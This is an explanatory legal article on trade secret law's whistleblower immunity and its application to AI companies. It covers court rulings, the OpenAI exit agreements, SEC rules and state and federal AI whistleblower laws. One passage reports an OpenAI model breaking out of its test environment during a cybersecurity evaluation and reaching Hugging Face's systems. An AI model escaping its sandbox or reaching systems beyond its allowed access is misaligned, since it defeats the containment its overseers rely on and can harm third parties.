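# Trade secret law's whistleblower immunity and the disclosure of AI secrets to regulators

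## The 2016 immunity and how courts have applied it

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets companies sue in US federal court over the theft of their trade secrets. It also shields a person who gives a trade secret, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This protection, the DTSA immunity, is in Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. The immunity's sponsors had financial fraud and abuses in government contracting in mind. Legal commentators have since applied it to AI companies, whose employees may know of wrongdoing that they cannot prove without handing over technical secrets.

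### Trade secrets and the fear of a lawsuit

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The statutory definition, reproduced in the law firm Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (2019), covers "scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" and includes programs and codes among its examples. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, easily fit this definition because they are expensive to produce and a competitor with a copy could run the model without paying for the training. The results of a company's internal tests can also qualify, since a rival could learn from them which methods work, though results that would merely embarrass the company are harder to classify as trade secrets.

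Companies protect such information with nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a worker to share it. In late 2015, Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their attorneys for breaking these agreements. An employee could be sued even if the documents went only to the government and no competitor saw them. Courts did recognize a defense for disclosures that served the public interest, but it depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the employee had obtained the material. Nobody could be sure beforehand that it would apply, and most employees had never heard of it. Consulting a lawyer cost money and could add to the employee's legal risk.

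### Menell's proposal and the Leahy-Grassley amendment

Menell proposed a "sealed disclosure/trusted intermediary" exception that would let employees disclose trade secrets, but only to people who already have a duty to keep them confidential. Federal rules hold officials accountable for releasing trade secrets without authorization, and attorneys must protect their clients' confidences. Menell reasoned that a secret disclosed to such people keeps its commercial value, so the owner loses only the ability to hide lawbreaking. He also wanted every NDA to include a notice of the exception, because it can't encourage employees to come forward if they don't know about it.

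The plan depends on whether the government, as intermediary, can be trusted to keep secrets safe. Menell (2017) discusses this question in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, under the headings of leakage and untrustworthy intermediaries.

An early draft of that article reached congressional staff working on the DTSA. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley turned the idea into an amendment, and the Senate Judiciary Committee backed it unanimously in January 2016. Grassley promised that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft when responsibly exposing misconduct". Congress passed the bill on April 27 (Wilmoth, 2016, *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act*), and it became law on May 11.

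Federal law already had a narrower exception. It covered reports to a government body only if that body had "lawful authority with respect to that violation", according to the editorial notes in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Congress removed that condition, so an employee who reports to the wrong agency keeps the immunity. This is useful in a field like AI, where it is often unclear which agency is in charge.

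### What section 1833(b) covers

The statute, which Lexaris' *18 USC 1833* reprints in full, gives the immunity to "an individual", a broader term than "employee". A later paragraph defines "employee" to include contractors and consultants, so an outside tester whom an AI company hires to probe a model should count as an employee. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law.

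The whistleblower must disclose the secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney. The disclosure may reach the official indirectly, so a lawyer can take the documents to an agency on a client's behalf. Read literally, the statute does not require the attorney to be the whistleblower's own, because it says "an attorney" here but "the attorney of the individual" in the paragraph on retaliation suits.

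The person must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The suspicion need not prove correct, but it must concern a violation of law. The immunity therefore does not cover an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous but that releasing it would break no law, even if the worry is well founded.

A separate part of the immunity lets a person put a trade secret in a complaint or another document in a lawsuit if the filing is under seal, meaning closed to the public. That part does not contain the word "solely". Someone who sues an employer for retaliation (firing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report) may also give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case. Any document containing the secret must be filed under seal, and the person may not disclose it further without a court order.

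Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer the employee to a policy document on reporting violations. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after May 11, 2016. An employer who gave no notice cannot collect attorney fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from that employee, but can still sue and recover ordinary damages. According to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, a federal court in Michigan applied this rule in *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017) and denied the trade secret owners both attorney fees and exemplary damages.

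The last paragraph, (b)(5), limits the immunity. Except where the section expressly provides otherwise, the immunity does not excuse acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Courts and lawyers have read that sentence in quite different ways.

The section does not forbid retaliation. An employer can fire someone for a protected disclosure without violating the section, and the employee has to find a claim in another statute. The permitted recipients do not include journalists or, on the natural reading of "Federal, State, or local", foreign regulators, so an employee of a California company who sent documents to a regulator in Brussels would not have the immunity.

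The immunity also removes liability only under trade secret law. Mondaq's *Whistleblowers and Trade Secrets* lists claims that an employer may still bring, including breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property). These claims are not easy to win, but the employee still has to defend against them. The employer generally has to show harm and damages, and some courts excuse the breach of a confidentiality agreement when the documents relate to a whistleblower claim.

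### Unum Group v. Loftus

The first reported decision on the immunity came seven months after the Act and went against the employee. Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985 and was a director in its disability insurance business. In its complaint, Unum (2016) alleged that its lawyers interviewed him on September 21, 2016, in an internal investigation of claims practices, and that security cameras recorded him carrying out two full boxes and a briefcase the following Sunday. It alleged that he left with a shopping bag full of documents two evenings later, and that on September 29 he declined to answer an investigator's questions and walked out with his company laptop and another full bag. His lawyer eventually returned the laptop but kept the papers, and Unum sued for misappropriation of trade secrets and conversion.

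Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims. He argued that he had given the documents to his attorney to investigate and report a violation of law. Judge Timothy Hillman of the federal court in Massachusetts refused on December 6, 2016. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and support. According to *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), a court can dismiss a case on such a defense only if the facts in the complaint and similar material establish it "with certitude". Unum's complaint did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had filed no lawsuit of his own that might have supplied this information.

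Hillman then granted an injunction on the conversion claim alone. It required Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy every copy, and state under oath whether any third party had received them. An employer who cannot overcome the immunity may therefore still recover the papers by pleading that they are its property. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that the case closed on February 24, 2017, less than three months after the injunction.

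Menell criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argued that Congress chose the word "immunity", and that an immunity ends a case before the expense of litigation begins. He cited *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), in which the Supreme Court described the qualified immunity of government officers as an immunity from suit and more than a "mere defense". Under Hillman's approach, he argued, any employer could force a whistleblower through litigation by disputing the motive. Menell also thought the lack of a whistleblower lawsuit proved nothing, because such suits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, begin under seal, and the company is not supposed to know about them. The injunction also revealed to Unum what a possible investigation might contain, and it barred Loftus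 from giving the documents to any third party, presumably including the government, without the court's permission.

He proposed dividing the burden differently. Once an employee swears to having given the documents in confidence to a lawyer or an official, solely to report or investigate a violation, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence of some other disclosure or purpose. Without that evidence, the trade secret claim should end.

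Menell developed the idea behind the section and knew it better than almost anyone, but he was not a neutral reader. His complaint about the injunction is strong, because an order that makes a whistleblower ask a judge before going to the authorities is hard to reconcile with a statute meant to let people go to them. His argument from the word "immunity" is weaker. The operative phrase, "shall not be held criminally or civilly liable", concerns the outcome of a case and does not clearly protect an individual from being sued. The section also contains no procedure for the early sworn statement he had in mind.

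### Christian v. Lannett and the race to court

Wendy Christian won where Loftus had lost, but the facts of her case were very different. The drug company Lannett fired her in January 2015, and she sued for discrimination. During discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had kept and had given to her attorneys. Lannett countersued under the DTSA. The Act does not apply to disclosures made before May 2016, so only her disclosure to her lawyers during discovery counted. In March 2018 a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered it. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) quotes the judge's reason, that she had made the disclosure "pursuant to a discovery Order of this Court". He also faulted Lannett for offering no facts to suggest that Christian or her counsel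 meant to show the documents to anyone else.

That is a weak precedent for a person who secretly copies files and takes them to a regulator. Its practical lesson is that suing first can help. Christian had done so, and the judge could see from her own case what violations she was alleging, whereas Loftus had to argue from a complaint written by his employer.

Courts in other cases also declined to accept the immunity at the outset. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a California court could not tell whether an employee had made her complaints to a state agency "in confidence", so sending documents to the government does not by itself satisfy that condition. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* describes *Argos v. Young* (2019), in which a Georgia court refused early immunity to an employee who had since joined a competitor. He said he had copied documents so that his attorney could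 investigate and file a False Claims Act suit. Based on these cases, IPWatchdog advises companies to get to court first and present their own account of events.

### FirstEnergy v. Pircio

Of these rulings, *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, discusses the section most fully. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy with financial compliance. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded files from a shared workspace and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies alleged that he downloaded 57 files and did so after Clearsulting had fired him. Both companies sued, and Judge J. Philip Calabrese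 dismissed the trade secret claims before discovery.

The companies first argued that discovery might show that Pircio had not acted "solely" to report wrongdoing. Calabrese called this speculation. He held that mixed motives did not matter where the complaint alleged no disclosure to anyone but the lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. He thus tested "solely" by who received the documents, which is a far easier test for an employee to meet than one requiring pure motives.

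The companies also argued that the section protects only disclosure, not acquisition, so they could still sue over how Pircio got the files. Troutman had told companies much the same in 2019. Calabrese disagreed. The DTSA punishes acquisition only by "improper means", such as theft or bribery, and he read that term as not including exceeding one's authorized access. Otherwise a whistleblower would be immune for handing over a document but liable for having it. He read (b)(5) as leaving room for other statutes, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. That law did not help the companies either, because the federal appeals court for the region applied it to hackers, not to insiders who misuse their access. Three months later, the Supreme Court also read the anti-hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. An employee who breaks into a restricted system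 would still be in a much worse position than Pircio.

Calabrese agreed with Hillman rather than Menell on the burden of proof, calling immunity an affirmative defense "without question". Pircio won early only because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which his lawyer said exactly who had received the documents, in words that closely followed the statute. Calabrese called this unusual, and a more careful employer would leave such a letter out. Even so, he and the judge in *Christian* both refused to let an employer proceed on suspicion alone, which in practice moves the law somewhat closer to the rule Menell wanted.

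Calabrese held that Clearsulting could not sue for breach of contract over conduct that section 1833(b) protects, because its employment agreement incorporated the section's text. The notice requirement may therefore matter more than its weak penalty suggests, since an employer who copies the immunity into an NDA may also be giving up the right to enforce the NDA against a protected report. An employee whose contract only refers to a policy document, or does not mention the immunity at all, has a harder argument. But Calabrese dismissed the rest of the contract claim, along with other claims under Ohio law, without prejudice, so the companies could bring them again in state court.

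### Bulk copying and the press

None of these decisions sets a limit on how much an employee may take. Christian kept the immunity despite taking 22,000 pages, while the unknown contents of Loftus's boxes counted against him. Employers can use the words "solely for the purpose" to challenge mass copying, since a person who copies everything will struggle to explain how each file bears on the suspected violation. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a Utah case that *FirstEnergy* discusses, the court protected disclosures to counsel and the Department of Justice but not the use of the same material to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits.

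A 2025 ruling involved copying on a larger scale. Joshua Callington audited working conditions for UL, which checks whether its customers' suppliers meet social standards. He became a named source for a *New York Times* article on migrant child labor that such audits had missed. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) recounts that UL found he had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession and given the newspaper an unknown number of them through Dropbox. UL fired him and sued for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract and conversion, among other claims.

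Callington asked the federal court in Chicago to strike the complaint under an Oregon law that protects speech on public matters. In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but she held that the whistleblower statutes establish no public policy protecting people who give an employer's confidential documents to the press. She contrasted his case with disclosures to government authorities or in official proceedings, which statutes do protect. According to the law firm, her reasoning rested on who received the documents, not how many there were.

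## How scholars and lawyers extended the argument to AI, 2019 to 2024

None of these early cases involved an AI company. Sonia Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the immunity could help expose discriminatory software. Lawyers later used the SEC's whistleblower rules to challenge the agreements that OpenAI had departing employees sign.

### Katyal's argument from algorithmic bias

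Katyal, a colleague of Menell's at Berkeley, was writing about civil rights. She worried about programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place to live, and that can disadvantage women or racial minorities without anyone outside the company noticing. A woman does not know when an algorithm has withheld a job advertisement from her, so she has no reason to sue. Katyal's argument does not involve catastrophic risk, although she cites a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others that suggested studying whistleblower protection as a way to prevent the misuse of AI.

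She blamed part of the problem on intellectual property law. Supreme Court decisions in 2010 and 2014 had made software hard to patent, and copyright protects only the exact expression of code. Companies therefore relied on trade secrecy, which lets them refuse inspection altogether. When North Carolina law required Diebold, a maker of voting machines, to place its source code in escrow, the company withdrew from the state instead.

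The DTSA immunity appealed to Katyal because it allows an investigation without making trade secrets public. Like Menell, she trusted lawyers and officials to keep a company's secrets, and she pointed out that the government already handles such material. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews drug makers' clinical data and manufacturing methods in secret. If an agency released a trade secret, the owner could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Employees also know how a system works and what data trained it, which outside researchers often cannot find out.

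Katyal valued the immunity mainly because the phrase "violation of law" is so broad. Some whistleblower statutes cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as corporate fraud, while the immunity applies to violations of any law, including the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the statutes on health and children's privacy. She expected companies to check their systems more carefully if they knew that any engineer might report them.

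Her evidence that employees would come forward is only suggestive. She cites figures showing that employee tips revealed nearly 40 percent of fraud cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. But bias in a trained model, unlike a false invoice, may not be visible to any one employee. In two of her own examples, rigged traffic lights in Italy and a faulty breathalyzer in New Jersey, outsiders uncovered the problem. Her most prominent whistleblower, Christopher Wylie of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told his story to a newspaper, and the immunity would not have covered that disclosure.

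Katyal recognized several limits. Source code reveals little about a machine learning system, whose behavior also depends on its data, so investigators have to run the system. They may need outside experts, and she thought the immunity might have to cover those experts too. Companies might also respond by letting fewer employees see the algorithm and watching those employees more closely. She cited a court's warning in a Sarbanes-Oxley Act case that whistleblower policy does not authorize disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of documents. She also wanted an exception to the federal anti-hacking law, which became less pressing when the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021.

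AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, cites her article among the academic sources in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026).

### What the SEC's rules add

The DTSA immunity does not protect an employee from a contract suit, offer a reward or forbid retaliation. The SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, addresses all three problems, but only for reports of possible securities violations.

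Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule therefore blocks the kind of contract claim that the DTSA leaves open. But only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, so an employee who discovers an illegal clause depends on the agency to act.

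The rule applies to any person, including a private company. Private companies sell securities when they raise money from investors, and securities fraud laws cover those sales. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

Those awards range from 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, if the sanctions exceed $1 million and the whistleblower voluntarily supplied original information. A person who reports only an illegal NDA may get nothing, since the fine is often below that threshold. An employer might also argue that someone hoping for an award has not acted "solely" to report a violation, as the DTSA requires. Judge Calabrese's approach in the Pircio case, which looked at who received the documents, would defeat that argument, but other courts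 don't have to follow it.

The SEC may not disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with exceptions such as evidence it must give to a defendant in a public proceeding. People can also submit tips anonymously, but they need a lawyer if they want an award. These protections are probably weaker in practice for someone on a small AI research team, because a technically detailed tip may point to the few people who could have written it.

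Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this right to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had told senior management about suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he went to the SEC, and the Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. Employees who raise a concern internally first, as most companies ask, therefore lack this protection if they are fired before they report to the SEC.

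The report must also concern a possible securities violation, and a dangerous AI model is not in itself a violation. Suppose a company raising money tells investors it tests every model for its ability to help hackers, but an engineer knows it skipped the tests on its latest model. The engineer could report that as a possible violation, because the false statement may have misled investors about something important to their decision. If the company had admitted skipping the tests, or had never discussed testing, the engineer would have a much weaker case even though the model was equally dangerous. The SEC could fine a company for misleading investors, but it has no power over how the company trains or releases a model.

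### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported on the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. She wrote, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April over safety concerns, still refused to sign.

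Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, except where the promise was mutual.

On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information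 about risks after other channels had failed.

That last request goes well beyond the DTSA, which never protects disclosure to the public. The signatories said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was not yet regulated.

### The complaint to the SEC

Other OpenAI whistleblowers, who remained anonymous, filed a complaint with the SEC, and on July 1 their lawyers wrote to the agency's chair asking for an investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy of the letter. Grassley, one of the two sponsors of the DTSA immunity, said the agreements appeared to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from receiving the compensation due to them.

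The lawyers attacked four features of the agreements:

- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to waive the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

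If the agreements contained these terms, the SEC had a strong case. In 2015 it brought its first action of this kind against KBR, an engineering and contracting company. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they needed permission from its legal department before discussing the investigations with anyone else. The SEC knew of no employee whom the requirement had stopped from reporting, but it still imposed a $130,000 penalty. KBR also had to make reasonable efforts to contact employees who had signed the statement and tell them that they did not need permission to contact the government.

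The KBR case was especially useful to the whistleblowers' lawyers because OpenAI had already begun to change its agreements. The SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company wrote its confidentiality statement before Dodd-Frank and agreed to amend it. The lawyers argued that OpenAI likewise could not escape a penalty by correcting its documents after the press had exposed them. They also cited cases in which the SEC had punished companies for making employees waive whistleblower awards, and the $18 million that J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024 over confidentiality agreements with clients.

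OpenAI told *The Washington Post*, which first reported the letter, that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. But a policy that permits reports does little to help someone whose contract forbids them, and Rule 21F-17 applies to past agreements as well as current ones.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the agency did anything in response, though five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. SEC investigations are normally confidential and many close without any announcement, so the silence is hard to interpret. The agency was still penalizing such clauses in September 2024, when it fined seven other companies more than $3 million in total for violating the rule. The lawyers had also relied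 on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told agencies to use existing law against AI-related harms. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The missing DTSA notice

The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, also invoked the DTSA. Its fact sheet argued that the agreements potentially violated that act, Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*.

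The claim about missing notice is the weakest part of the complaint, because an employer who omits notice of the immunity loses only some remedies in a trade secret suit. The DTSA does not impose a fine or void the contract, and the SEC cannot enforce the notice requirement. The employee keeps the immunity even without notice. OpenAI could also have complied by referring to a separate policy document, so the text of the exit agreement alone would not prove that it failed to give notice.

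The omission could still be evidence for the claim under Rule 21F-17, which depends on whether an agreement impedes people from going to the SEC. An employee who reads a lifelong ban on criticism, with no mention of any lawful way to report wrongdoing, may reasonably conclude that there isn't one. The DTSA would then be useful mainly for showing what a lawful agreement ought to contain, and any penalty would come under the SEC's rule.

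### AI companies on the stock market

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offered limited protection to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, because it mainly covers publicly traded companies and both were private. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of an SEC rule.

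The act fills the gap that *Digital Realty* left by protecting reports to supervisors as well as to federal agencies or Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that a violation occurred and must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a public company's private contractors, which may help people at outside firms that test AI models.

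Most leading AI developers now fall under the act. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November with a Nasdaq listing that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The main exception is OpenAI, which is still private. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

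An Anthropic engineer who tells a manager that the company has misstated its safety testing to shareholders can therefore claim federal protection against retaliation. An OpenAI engineer who makes the same complaint internally generally cannot, and would have to report to the SEC to be protected by Dodd-Frank. Employees of a public company also have more to report, because the company must regularly publish reports on its business and risks, any of which may contain a false statement about AI. The law firm Debevoise, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), lists the SEC's scrutiny of AI disclosures among the whistleblower risks that companies face.

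### Sprankling's objection

All of these routes depend on some violation of law. John Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, published in the South Carolina Law Review in 2024, argues that this makes the DTSA immunity inadequate. Sprankling, a law professor at the University of the Pacific, observed that the United States had no comprehensive regulation of AI, so an employee could believe that a system threatened human life without a reasonable basis for suspecting that anyone had broken the law.

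He gave two examples. In the first, somebody uses AI to create a biological weapon, and both the weapon and its existence are trade secrets. In the second, employees become convinced that an advanced AI program is itself a serious risk to humanity. The first is a poor illustration because developing a biological weapon is already a federal crime, so the immunity would probably cover a report about it. The second is better because a company can build and sell such a program without violating any statute.

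Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this accident and sent the technical details to a government agency beforehand might have been unable to name any law the company was violating.

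Katyal's broad reading of "violation of law" answers part of the objection. If a company has publicly promised to contain its models and knows that it can't, an employee may suspect deceptive business practices or securities fraud. But the reading helps only when the company has said something false, so it protects employees more at companies that make detailed safety promises than at companies that promise nothing.

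The older common law defense does not always require the disclosed information to concern lawbreaking. Sprankling notes that it can also cover information relevant to public health or safety, but the defense is as unpredictable as it was before 2016.

Sprankling therefore proposed that any future federal statute on AI extend the immunity to people who give a trade secret involving AI to a designated official in confidence, if they have good grounds to believe the secret poses a "significant risk" to public health or safety. Congress has not passed the comprehensive law he expected, but later whistleblower bills also cover some dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

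His proposal is narrower than the DTSA in one respect, because it mentions only a designated official, not attorneys. Naming particular officials would help ensure that the recipient can understand the material and store it safely. But an engineer who wanted legal advice before approaching the government might have to show a lawyer the secret without immunity, unless the engineer also suspected a violation of law. Congress would need to fix that and decide how likely or severe a "significant risk" has to be.

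Sprankling also dealt only with liability for the disclosure. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, by default, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, though state law or a statute for a particular industry may. Under Sprankling's proposal, an AI company could not win a trade secret suit against an engineer who warned the government, but in many cases it could still fire that engineer.

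## AI whistleblower laws and bills that send reports to government, 2025 to 2026

Sprankling wanted to widen the immunity from trade secret suits. Legislators who took up AI whistleblowing in 2025 focused instead on employers' power to fire whistleblowers. Most of their laws and bills use regulator-only reporting, meaning they protect reports made outside the company only if those reports go to government.

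### Two proposals for reporting danger

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, reads the DTSA as letting an AI employee disclose secrets only to the government, in confidence, and only to report lawbreaking. It sees good reasons to limit who may receive secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could acquire a rival's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce those capabilities.

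Like Sprankling, LawAI objected to limiting protection to reports of lawbreaking. Suppose a company releases a model after tests show that someone who makes a little effort to get around its safeguards can get extremely effective help making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. If the release broke no law, the statute would not protect an employee who reported it.

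LawAI recommended protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades, and an Illinois statute extends one to private workers. To decide whether a danger qualified, a federal appeals court in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. A test showing that a model already on sale can guide a novice through making a pathogen would have a good chance of meeting this standard. A general fear that AI will escape human control probably would not. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) accept that the law will leave highly speculative warnings unprotected.

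To address companies' concerns about their secrets, LawAI suggested protecting whistleblowers' reports of danger only when they go to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the state's advisers on AI, that such an office would also help whistleblowers. Without one, there may be no clear chain of command for handling a report, and a whistleblower who risked their career to send it may never learn whether anyone read it. LawAI thought the natural choice was whichever agency already collected information from AI developers, which at that time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

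Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, proposed letting AI whistleblowers give secrets to oversight bodies without breaching their employment contracts, while keeping public disclosure illegal. They also wanted Congress to extend the DTSA immunity to information that "poses significant risk to public welfare". LawAI's proposal would stop an employer from firing a worker over a danger report, and theirs would also stop the employer from suing over the secrets it contained. They quote one AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

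### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

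SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with authority over risk. Other California employees have protection only when they report a violation of SB 53 or another law.

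The draft of SB 53 that LawAI reviewed prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, and LawAI feared that this wording would not cover an NDA with an individual employee. The enacted law addresses this by also forbidding contracts that suppress protected disclosures. However, the draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, while METR describes the enacted protections as applying to employees, so outside testers may have lost protection.

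Critics mainly object to the term "catastrophic risk". The danger must threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few sources, such as weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that the AI carries out autonomously, or an AI that escapes its developer's control. LawAI gave the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. Lowering the threshold from the draft's 100 people to 50 did not help an employee who reports such a model, because conventional explosives are still not on the list. Tech Policy Press also considers the threshold too high, noting that the ordinary danger standard has never required a catastrophe.

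New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties on the same kinds of companies. METR describes whistleblower provisions for California and Illinois but none specific to RAISE. A New York worker would therefore rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law. Wilson and colleagues note that this law already covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. It would also determine whether an NDA can block the worker's report.

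Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, although its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits start a year later. It comes closest to LawAI's hotline, since risk staff can report to the attorney general through an existing Workplace Rights Hotline. They can also report to the state's emergency management agency, federal authorities or people inside the company. Like California, Illinois forbids contracts that suppress these reports. SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act, without specifying who may receive it. METR concludes that this provision may protect disclosure to the press or the public, but it would not protect the worker from a trade secret suit, since the DTSA immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

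### The bills in Congress

Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
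- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Under the bill, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief and may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. The bill does not create the designated office that LawAI recommended, so a whistleblower would have to choose among many recipients whose ability to store technical secrets varies widely.

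Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the deadline's importance with the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower whose complaint the department took nearly four years to investigate. A worker who won would receive reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for legal costs.

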